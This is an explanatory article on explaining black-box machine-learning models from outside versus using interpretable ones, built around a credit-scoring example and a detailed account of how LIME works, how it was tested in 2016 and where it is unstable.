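# Explaining machine learning models as black boxes, and when an interpretable model is accurate enough to replace one

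## What is a black-box model, and what does it mean to explain one from outside?

A black box is a model whose predictions people can observe but whose workings they cannot read. The model may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. Banks, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, which patient needs attention and who gets bail, and the people affected often want to know why the model made a particular prediction. Some researchers study the model from outside by varying its inputs and watching how the outputs change. Others instead build a model that is simple enough to read.

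### A model as a function

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan. It has tabular data (data in rows and named columns) on 10,000 past loans. Each row lists facts about the borrower, called features: the number of late payments in the previous two years, debts as a share of yearly income, and the age of the borrower's oldest account. The last column records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A model is a function *f* that takes an applicant's features *x* and returns a score *f(x)*, here a measure of the risk of default. The bank picks a cut-off and refuses every applicant whose score reaches it.

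The bank is invented, but real credit scoring looks much like this. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) cites a 2011 technical report in which the American scoring company FICO says it trains its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The features include the average age of accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

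Nobody writes *f* by hand. The bank chooses a hypothesis space, meaning the set of all models that its learning method could return, such as all weighted sums of the three features. An algorithm then searches that set for a model with a low empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training data:

empirical risk of *f* = (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of training loans, *yᵢ* is the outcome of loan *i*, and *L* is the penalty for a bad prediction. In the simplest case, *L* is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

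A model with a low empirical risk may still predict poorly for new applicants. A list of past borrowers' customer numbers and outcomes would make no mistakes on the 10,000 old loans but would be useless for the next applicant. The bank cares about the true risk, which is the expected loss on new applicants from the same source. It cannot compute the true risk, but it can estimate it by training the model on 8,000 of the loans and counting the errors on the other 2,000. A model that gets 1,700 of those 2,000 right has a test accuracy of 85%.

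That figure holds for future applicants only as long as they resemble past ones, and credit scoring gives people a reason to change their behavior. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

Anyone can measure test accuracy without looking inside the model, since the calculation needs only predictions and outcomes. Lipton argues that people want interpretations when accuracy leaves out something they care about. For example, a bank has to obey discrimination law as well as predict defaults, and compliance with that law is hard to express in a loss function.

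### Too complex, or closed

Say the training produces a small table of points:

- 20 points for each late payment in the past two years
- 15 points if debts exceed 40% of yearly income
- minus 10 points if the oldest account is more than ten years old
- refuse the loan at 40 points or more

Maria applies for a loan with two late payments, debts equal to half her income and a twelve-year-old account. She gets 40 + 15 − 10 = 45 points, so the bank refuses her. She can use the table to check the sum and see that with one fewer late payment she would have had 25 points and got the loan.

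If the bank keeps the table on its own server and sends Maria only the word "refused", the model is a black box to her, even though the bank's analysts can still read it at a glance.

The bank could instead replace the table with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. If the forest had 500 trees with 200 end points each and the bank published all of them, Maria could trace her application through every tree and confirm the refusal. She would still have no general idea of what counts for or against an applicant.

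| | The owner publishes it | The owner withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple enough to read** | The points table on the bank's website | The same table on a private server |
| **Too complex to read** | The forest, with all 500 trees | The forest behind an application form |

Only the top left cell contains no black boxes. The distinction comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) also gives a probable example of a simple model that is kept secret. The example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, and experts designed it without any standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand the model if the company released it, but she can't prove this because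 the formula is still a trade secret.

If a model is complex but open, an outsider at least knows which variables it uses and what form it has, and can try to analyse it piece by piece. If it is closed, the outsider may not even be able to submit test cases. Rudin adds that the owner of a closed model has a motive to make it complicated, because competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very simple one.

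It can be hard to say which cell of the table a real decision belongs in, as the German credit agency SCHUFA shows. According to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, the agency replaced its main score on 17 March 2026 with a points system of twelve criteria that consumers can recalculate themselves. (Mondaq says the old score used about 250 data attributes; other reports say about 100.) Half a year later, *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reported on an investigation by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, which found that SCHUFA also runs other models, including a separate score for mortgages, and that some of these models are more complex. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims. But a consumer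 can recompute one score without knowing which score a mortgage lender looked at.

### Explaining a model through its outputs

Query access means being able to submit inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing else about it. Suppose a consumer group has query access to the bank's forest. It can enter Maria's application, then enter it again with one late payment rather than two, then with lower debts, and see how the score changes. If the bank were using the points table instead and returned the full score, the group could recover the whole table with a modest number of such queries. The forest is harder to recover because the effect of a late payment may depend on everything else in the application.

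An explanation that relies on query access alone is model-agnostic, meaning the same procedure works on a forest, a neural network or a points table. Post hoc explanation is a wider term that covers any explanation a separate procedure produces after training, including procedures that need access to the model's internals. Saliency maps, for example, are heat maps that mark the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. The usual versions use the network's internal gradients, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) explains, so query access is not enough to produce them.

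Many post hoc explanations take the form of a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Maria can read the attributions directly from the points table: +40 for late payments, +15 for debts and −10 for account age. The forest contains no such numbers, so someone has to decide what a "share" means when features act in combination, then construct the numbers from the forest's outputs.

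Another form is the surrogate, a simple model fitted to the black box's outputs instead of to the real outcomes. The consumer group could run 5,000 made-up applicants through the forest, collect the decisions and train a points table to reproduce them. That would be a global surrogate, meant to hold for all applicants. If the group used only applicants who closely resemble Maria, it would get a local surrogate, good for her case but perhaps for nobody else's. LIME, the best-known surrogate method, builds local surrogates. Explanations in general are also called local if they concern one prediction and global if they concern the model's behaviour over all inputs. The two can differ without either being wrong. For example, late payments may matter most across the whole population, while Maria's debts decided her own application.

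The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the black box. Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Suppose the forest decides 850 of 1,000 held-back loans correctly, and the surrogate agrees with the forest on 900 of the 1,000. The surrogate's fidelity is 90%, but its accuracy could be anything from 75% to 95%, depending on how many of the 100 disagreements are on loans the forest got right.

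Rudin uses the same 90% figure to argue that fidelity which sounds high may be too low for decisions about people. At that level, one explanation in ten is wrong, and Maria cannot tell whether hers is one of them. High fidelity also does not show that the surrogate works the way the black box does. If late payments are more common in some postcodes than in others, a surrogate could imitate the forest fairly well by using postcodes, even though the forest never received them. For this reason, Rudin prefers the term "summaries of predictions" to "explanations".

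A figure from the SCHUFA reform is easy to misread in the same way. *SCHUFA-Geheimnis gelüftet*, an article on the finance site finanzen.net, reports that 83% of people stayed in the same score class when the new points replaced the old bank score. The new score is not strictly a surrogate, but the 83% still measures how well the two scores agree, not which one predicts defaults better.

### What "interpretable" can mean

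An interpretable model is one whose parts (rules, points, curves) a person can read to follow a prediction. Those parts show what the model actually computes, so no second model is needed to explain it. How much the reader must be able to do is less settled. Lipton found that papers used "interpretable" for several different properties, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

**Simulatability** means that a person can take the inputs and the whole model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A person could easily do this with Maria's table but not with a table of 300 rows, even though both are the same type of model. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable just because of their type. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a very deep tree. He also notes that a larger model doesn't always take more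 work per prediction. Rudin gives the example of a loan model that refuses credit if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as a recent missed payment together with a high share of delinquent accounts. Nobody could keep the whole list in mind, but a refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied to her.

**Decomposability** requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have a plain meaning by itself. Generalized additive models, which add up one curve per feature, are the standard example. Few people could calculate such a model's prediction in their heads, but anyone can see from the curve for late payments where the risk rises. The inputs must be understandable too, so a model with a feature named "component 17" would not qualify. A part that is easy to read can still mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination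 can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, which is reassuring for a bank that retrains its model every month. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

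Later work uses this last term differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to models whose route from input to output is clear, such as a nearest-neighbour model, which would score Maria by looking up the past borrowers most like her. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use it the same way in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) goes further and nests the properties, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is plausible if the term refers to the finished model, but it does not hold if the term refers to training. A loan officer could have jotted Maria's table on an envelope, leaving a model that anyone could run but whose origin no one could vouch for. Conversely, a logistic regression on 5,000 engineered features has a well-understood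 training procedure, but nobody can run it by hand.

There is no accepted way to measure interpretability. Billa and colleagues compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but they used structural proxies, such as the number of features in a linear model or the size of a tree, instead of trying to score interpretability itself. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, because what counts as readable depends on the field. So a claim that an interpretable model does just as well as a black box is incomplete until someone specifies how large the model may be and who has to read it.

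### Two questions

The bank's forest has 85% test accuracy. If the best points table also reaches 85%, the bank can use the table without losing accuracy, and nobody needs to probe a model from outside. If the table reaches only 80%, the bank has a reason to keep the forest, and people who want to understand its decisions still have to submit queries or read through 500 trees. What can they learn about a model from queries alone, and when does a readable model predict well enough to make the queries unnecessary?

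Researchers disagree about how often the bank will be in the 80% case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that using only readable models is often a severe limitation, and they recommend using whatever model works best and explaining it from outside. Rudin replies that on structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between readable models and black boxes. She bases this partly on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one. If that set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read.

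## Why separate the explanation from the model?

At a 2016 workshop in New York, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued for explaining models as black boxes. They listed five advantages of separating the explanation from the model, and described three of them as kinds of flexibility.

### Twenty years of earlier methods

The technique dates back to at least 1996, when Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. This algorithm submits real and made-up cases to a neural network and fits a decision tree to the outputs. They treated the network purely as a black box and noted that TREPAN could also be used on other opaque models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), extended the claim to "any other learned model".

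TREPAN's tree describes the whole model, but other researchers wanted to explain single predictions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an explanation as the gradient of the predicted probability, which gives how fast the probability would change if each feature rose slightly. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations, then computed explanations for another 4,512. Epoxides, a type of molecular group, generally raised the predicted risk, but not in steroids, an exception chemists had known about since 1983. A single ranking of features for the whole model would have hidden that exception.

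In the chemistry experiment, Baehrens and colleagues calculated the gradient from the model's formula, so they needed more than query access. For classifiers that return only a label, they fitted a smooth model to the predicted labels and took its gradient.

A third approach hides features from the model. Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, split a prediction into contributions from each feature by hiding one feature at a time and averaging the model's output over that feature's possible values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used a logical "or" to show how this can go wrong. To put their example in terms of loans, suppose a bank refuses anyone who has late payments or high debts, and an applicant has both. Hiding either feature doesn't change the decision,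 because the other is enough for a refusal. Each feature therefore gets a contribution of zero, even though nothing else caused the refusal.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this by hiding every possible subset of features and dividing the resulting changes in the prediction among the features. If late payments and high debts each have a 1/2 chance, an applicant the bank knows nothing about has a 3/4 chance of refusal. Learning that the applicant has both raises the chance to 1, so each feature gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

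By 2016 researchers already had methods that only needed to query a model, explanations of single predictions, and simple models fitted to a black box's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues cited this work and drew on it to make a general argument against restricting the choice of model. They also proposed explaining a model in terms of features it doesn't use, whereas the earlier methods had all used the model's own inputs.

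### The five advantages

The main advantage that Ribeiro and colleagues claim is the freedom to use any model, however complex. Their example is predicting whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. They argue that the size of the vocabulary alone prevents a short rule set, decision tree or additive model from being accurate, and that words also affect one another, as in negation.

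The second of these reasons is better than the first. An additive model with a weight for each of 10,000 words is long, but a reader checking a four-word sentence needs only four of the weights. Negation is harder to handle, because a model that counts both "not" and "bad" as negative will misjudge "This is not bad". Giving every pair of words its own weight could fix this, but it would add about 50 million weights. The bank's loan data has three features, so it has only three pairs.

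For data like the bank's, someone has to measure how much less accurate a readable model would be, and the 1996 experiments show how easily that measurement can mislead. Craven and Shavlik compared neural networks with decision trees on four datasets, and the networks were more accurate on all of them. On a heart-disease dataset with 13 features, the networks classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, while two standard tree algorithms reached 71.0% and 74.6%. But the trees that TREPAN fitted to the networks' predictions, with no more than 15 decision points each, reached 81.8%. Fairly accurate small trees therefore existed, and the standard algorithms had failed to find them. The dataset covered only 303 patients, so the remaining gap of 2.7 points is about eight people.

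A separate explanation can also be adapted to its reader. One user may want the evidence for a prediction, another the evidence against it, and a third may ask what would have changed it. People also differ in how much detail they can handle. Ribeiro and colleagues cite the computer scientist Alex Freitas, who described one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. A developer who trains a rule-based model usually has to limit its length before knowing who will read it. With a separate explanation, the developer can give one reader three lines and another thirty without changing the model.

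It isn't clear that shorter is better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) questions the common assumption that simpler rule-based models are more interpretable than complex ones. If the paper is right, a developer who fixes the length in advance may choose one that is too short or too long.

However, a readable model can also support several kinds of explanation. Maria could see from her points table both what counted against her and what would have changed the result. A three-line explanation of a 500-tree forest must also leave out most of what the forest does, a drawback that a short extract from the table does not have. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring each explanation's fidelity so that users can trade it off against length, but this works only if users can trust the measurement.

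The argument is most convincing for models whose inputs people can't read. Many text models first turn words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no individual meaning. Even a short linear model is unreadable if those numbers are its features. An outside explanation can instead use an interpretable representation, such as the words in a sentence or the patches of an image, and show how the prediction changes when some of them are removed.

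Ribeiro and colleagues use the same kind of bar chart, with one bar per word, to explain how two very different classifiers judge the sentence "This is not bad". One is a logistic regression on single words, and the other is an LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, trained on sentence embeddings. The chart for the LSTM gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together make the sentence positive. The chart makes the prediction readable but doesn't show this interaction, so a reader who didn't know about it could conclude that the network treats "bad" on its own as positive.

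The other two advantages apply when an organisation has more than one model. If the bank replaces its points table with a set of curves, its loan officers have to learn a new format. If they already use model-agnostic bar charts, the bank can change the model and keep the charts. It can also use the charts to compare a new model with the old one, even if the two work in completely different ways.

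Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already made both points in 2010, and they repeated them in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013). The 2013 paper also describes a controlled experiment with 122 participants, and the results suggest that feature contributions helped people understand a model. Ribeiro and colleagues provide some evidence that explanations also help people compare models. Non-experts recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, were able to use LIME's explanations to choose which of two models would do better on new data.

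Both advantages are real, but familiar charts can hide important differences between models. Maria's chart might show the same bar for account age whether it explains the points table or the forest. For the table, the bar stands for a fixed 10 points that every applicant with an old account receives, while for the forest it may hold only for people very similar to her. A comparison is also fair only if the explanations are about equally faithful to both models. Otherwise, a difference between the charts may come from the explanation method.

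Ribeiro and colleagues say it is unclear what to do when one model is less accurate but more interpretable than another. Using the same charts for both doesn't settle that, and may even put the interpretable model at a disadvantage, because the charts don't show that the bank could have read that whole model.

### What the authors concede

Ribeiro and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of their approach. If a model is very complex, it may be impossible to understand as a whole from outside. Explanations of single predictions may also contradict one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on the others. The forest might count an old account in Maria's favour and against her neighbour. Both explanations could be correct, but Maria and her neighbour would struggle to work out a general rule about old accounts from them.

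For text models, the researchers had dealt with this by choosing a few representative explanations that didn't repeat one another, but they did not know how to extend the method to images or tabular data. That was a serious gap, since loan files and patient records are tabular.

Later that year, in *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) applied the selection method to two tabular datasets. They also acknowledged that someone who reads a local linear explanation cannot easily tell which other cases it applies to. In their example, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A chart of feature weights gives some idea of why the model predicted a low income for one person, but not whether the same reasons hold for the next. They proposed using if-then rules instead. One such rule is that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model will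 almost always predict the lower income, whatever the other features are. A reader can see at once whether the rule covers a given person.

Some decisions legally or ethically require an exact explanation, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal in those cases. The points table can provide an exact explanation, but a surrogate fitted to the forest is still an approximation, however high its fidelity.

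Feedback is also harder to use with the forest. If the bank's analysts think the points table gives old accounts too many points, they can change the 10 to 5, but the forest contains no such number. The analysts could remove account age and retrain the forest. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people can improve models by using explanations to find and remove bad features, but describe more powerful kinds of feedback as an unsolved problem.

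They also concede that an interpretable model may be the better choice when it uses "a small number of carefully engineered features" and is as accurate as a black box. This position is close to Rudin's, and both sides would probably give the bank the same advice if its points table were as accurate as the forest. Building such a model requires someone who knows the field to design those features.

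### If the readable model is just as accurate

If the bank's points table reaches 85%, the same as the forest, the bank gains no accuracy from being free to use any model. It also doesn't need to translate the features. Developers accept embeddings because they expect better predictions from them, but the bank already has a model that works well with readable features. Being able to vary the explanation still has some value, but the bank can answer most of what Maria might ask from the table.

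A model-agnostic tool still makes it easier to switch and compare models when all of them are readable. The bank may well want a common format for its loan, fraud and mortgage models. But the tool works just as well on a points table as on a forest, so these advantages give the bank no reason to prefer the forest. Running the tool on the table would also be a useful check, because the bank knows the true points and can see whether the tool recovers them.

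The main argument for choosing a black box is therefore that it is more accurate, which has to be tested. Ribeiro and colleagues support this argument with examples from text, images and audio, but their workshop paper does not measure how much accuracy an interpretable model loses. The loss could be large for classifying opinions in sentences and close to zero for loan decisions.

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models with 400 trees each on two tabular datasets, the income data and a set of hospital records, where the task was to predict whether and when a patient would be readmitted. They then looked for the if-then rules that covered the most cases while still predicting the model's output with high precision. Two rules covered 65% of the cases in the income data and 81% in the hospital data. Because the rules predict the model's output rather than what will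 happen to the patient, this doesn't show that they could replace the model, and the 400 trees may still be useful for the remaining cases. But when two rules account for so much of a model's behaviour, it is worth testing whether a somewhat longer list could replace it.

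## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the input, running them through the black box and fitting a linear model with few terms to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoning that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still simple enough to imitate near a single case.

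### What LIME minimises

For an input *x*, LIME chooses the model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box. If it is a classifier, *f* returns the probability of one class. The surrogate *g* comes from a family *G* of simple models. *G* could include decision trees or rule lists, but Ribeiro and colleagues used only linear models. *L* measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near *x*, and *Ω* measures how complex *g* is.

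The function *πₓ* defines what "near" means by giving each altered copy *z* a weight:

*πₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

*D* is a distance, and *σ*, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. A copy at distance *σ* from *x* has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. *L* is the weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

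*L* = Σ *πₓ*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

Each copy has two symbols because the black box and the surrogate take different inputs. *z* is the copy in the form the black box needs, such as a list of embeddings. *z′* is a row of ones and zeros that records which readable parts, such as words, are still present. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty *Ω* to zero if *g* uses at most *K* parts and to infinity if it uses more.

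The true outcome doesn't appear anywhere in these formulas. LIME therefore explains a wrong prediction in exactly the same way as a right one.

### The procedure

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise.
2. Make a copy with a random selection of the parts switched off.
3. Convert the copy into the black box's own format and record the output.
4. Weight the copy by its closeness to the original.
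5. After a few thousand copies, choose *K* parts and fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares.
6. Report the *K* coefficients, usually as a bar chart.

LIME picks *K* parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, then refits its linear model on those parts alone. It uses the lasso because finding the best *K* parts exactly would mean comparing too many combinations.

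In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, Google's image-classification network, took about ten minutes. For outsiders, the number of queries may be a bigger obstacle than the time. A consumer group that wanted a LIME chart for Maria would have to submit thousands of made-up loan applications, which the bank might not allow.

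### Text, images and tables

For text, the parts are words, and LIME switches a word off by deleting it from a copy of the text. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), for each copy the standard code picks a number between one and the number of distinct words in the text, then deletes that many distinct words at random, including all their repetitions. On average, a copy loses slightly more than half of its distinct words.

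A copy's weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed from it. With the default settings, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives a copy with half its words removed a weight of 0.50, compared with 1 for the full text. The "local" explanation of a long review therefore depends heavily on texts a reader would hardly recognise as the same review.

For images, the parts are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels, and LIME switches them off by turning them grey. In one test, Inception wrongly labelled an acoustic guitar as electric. LIME's explanation highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable. Superpixels cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since no set of patches accounts for the colour of the whole picture.

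Removing a value from a table may not leave a valid input, as with a loan application that has no debt figure. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what LIME does instead. It divides each numerical feature into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. For each copy, it picks a random bin for every feature and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each value falls in the same bin as the original.

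A bar for Maria's debts therefore compares her bin with the other three. Suppose the bank's bins for debts as a share of income run from 0 to 20%, 20 to 35%, 35 to 60% and above 60%. Maria's 50% is in the third bin. The points table adds 15 points for debts above 40%. If four-fifths of the values LIME draws from her bin are above 40%, her bin averages 12 points. The other bins average 0, 0 and 15 points, or 5 overall. LIME would give Maria's debts a coefficient of 12 − 5 = 7, although the table gave her 15 points for them.

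The 7 correctly shows how her bin compares with the others, but Maria would probably take it for the number of points she lost because of her debts.

### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a model scores how positive a sentence is, and only the words "not" and "bad" matter. The score is 0.9 with both words, 0.5 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad", and 0.5 with neither. There are only four possible copies of the sentence, with or without each word, so LIME can use all of them instead of sampling at random.

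If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is 0.3 + 0.40 × not + 0 × bad. The coefficient for "not" is the average score of the copies with the word minus the average score of those without it, which is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. The same calculation for "bad" gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

Now suppose the full sentence has weight 1, each copy with one word missing has weight 0.5, and the copy with both words missing has weight 0.25. The coefficients become 0.53 for "not" and 0.13 for "bad".

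| "not" | "bad" | Model's score | Surrogate, equal weights | Weight by closeness | Surrogate, weighted by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.81 |
| present | absent | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| absent | present | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| absent | absent | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Both fits use the same model and sentence, but "bad" has no influence in one explanation and a positive influence in the other. If the weights fall off even faster, the coefficients approach 0.8 and 0.4, the drops in score from deleting each word from the full sentence. Each explanation is the best linear fit for its own neighbourhood.

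None of them shows how the model actually works. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 if "not" is absent and raises it by 0.4 if "not" is present. The exact formula is

score = 0.5 − 0.4 × bad + 0.8 × (not × bad)

A linear surrogate has no term for the combination, so it has to divide the 0.8 between the two words. With equal weights, each word gets 0.4, which exactly cancels the −0.4 for "bad". A reader who sees no bar for "bad" would conclude the model ignores the word.

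In the LSTM chart that Ribeiro and colleagues published for "This is not bad", both "not" and "bad" had positive weight. The toy model produces the same pattern if copies closer to the original sentence count for more, but not if all copies count equally.

LIME can at least report how well the surrogate fits. In the toy example, the linear model accounts for 50% of the variation in the scores with equal weights and 68% with the closeness weights. A reader could tell from either figure that the bars leave something out.

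### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME ten years ago on the models of the time, so their results are little evidence of how well it explains current systems.

The first experiment checked whether LIME could find the features that a model really used. The researchers trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 book reviews and 1,600 DVD reviews, and kept another 400 of each for testing. They limited the models to ten features per review, so they knew which features LIME should find. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. The test favoured LIME because the explanations had room for every word the model used. It also didn't check whether the words' coefficients were right.

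The researchers then tested whether explanations help people choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first had learned from the original posts, which contain misleading clues. For example, the word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The second had learned from the posts after the researchers removed many such clues by hand.

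| | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on 1,638 web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the usual test accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers explanations of six posts, each explanation containing six words, and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Each setting had 100 participants. Most chose correctly, and they did best with LIME explanations of posts selected to cover many important words without repetition. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one by one, also led most people to the right choice, so the experiment is better evidence for showing people explanations in general than for LIME in particular.

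In another experiment, workers improved the original classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person, without the words that person had marked. Five new people then did the same for each of those ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, producing 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages and knew nothing about machine learning. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average.

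The best-known experiment used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 images in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to recognise snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

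The experiment had no control group, so some students may have noticed the snow only because they looked at the same pictures twice. The flaw was also easy to see once the explanation had greyed out the animal. The result shows that LIME can expose a crude shortcut, but not how often it would expose a subtle one or how often an explanation would make people trust a bad model.

### What the coefficients measure

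For several years nobody had worked out mathematically what LIME's coefficients mean, even for very simple models. Garreau and von Luxburg did this for tables, assuming that the black box is itself a linear model with slope *aⱼ* for feature *j*. With many samples, their formula for the coefficient amounts to

*aⱼ* × (average of feature *j* inside the input's bin − average outside it)

where both averages weight the samples by closeness. A feature that the model doesn't use has a slope of zero, so it gets a coefficient of zero, as it should.

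The bracket is a problem because it depends on the bins and the kernel width, not on the model. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the function 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂, with eight further features that had no effect. LIME correctly ignored those eight but gave *x*₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and *x*₂ one of about −4.1, even though the two matter equally. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, *x*₂ disappeared from the explanation. This happens when the averages inside and outside the bin are equal, which is possible for values in the middle bins.

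Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that the surrogate's prediction for the input being explained generally differs from the black box's prediction, however many samples LIME takes. They advise against attaching much importance to the size of the coefficients. If LIME can omit an important feature when explaining a linear model, they expect it to do worse on complicated models.

Mardaoui and Garreau found more reassuring results for text. If a model only checks whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. If the model checks for several words together, LIME gives large coefficients to all of them and small ones to the rest. Apart from sampling noise, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so the chart for a random forest is the average of the charts for its trees.

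The kernel width is a problem for text too. In one example, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width.

The theory for images is less developed. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that for smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients averages the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. This requires access to the network's internals, whereas LIME gets a similar result by only querying the model.

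### Instability and repairs

LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. How much they differ depends on the task. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. LIME averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Two variants that fill the hidden patches with realistic content instead of grey scored lower, at 0.852 and 0.723. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), an applied study of energy systems, also used ten runs. It found very consistent explanations for fault detection, but more variation when a neural network predicted energy use for buildings near the boundary between two types.

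More samples reduce this variation. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number their proof requires grows with *d*⁹ × exp(10/*ν*²), where *d* is the number of distinct words and *ν* is the kernel width. At the default width, the second factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. LIME needs far fewer samples in practice, and 100 runs on a review of 35 distinct words, each with the default 5,000 samples, matched the theory well. But the proof doesn't give users a practical way to decide how many samples are enough.

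Sampling more copies cannot fix a poor choice of neighbourhood. The "not bad" example used every possible copy and still gave two explanations. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the kernel width is especially hard to set when there are many features. It also notes that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so some copies may be unlike any real case.

Researchers have proposed many repairs to LIME. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites versions for graphs, time series and survival models, among others. Some repairs change how LIME chooses its copies of the input. *ABLE* (2025) lists *GLIME* (2023), CALIME and USLIME in this group. It builds its own local model from pairs of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the prediction. *ITL-LIME* (2025) is for small datasets and adds real cases from a related field to the data used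 to fit the local model.

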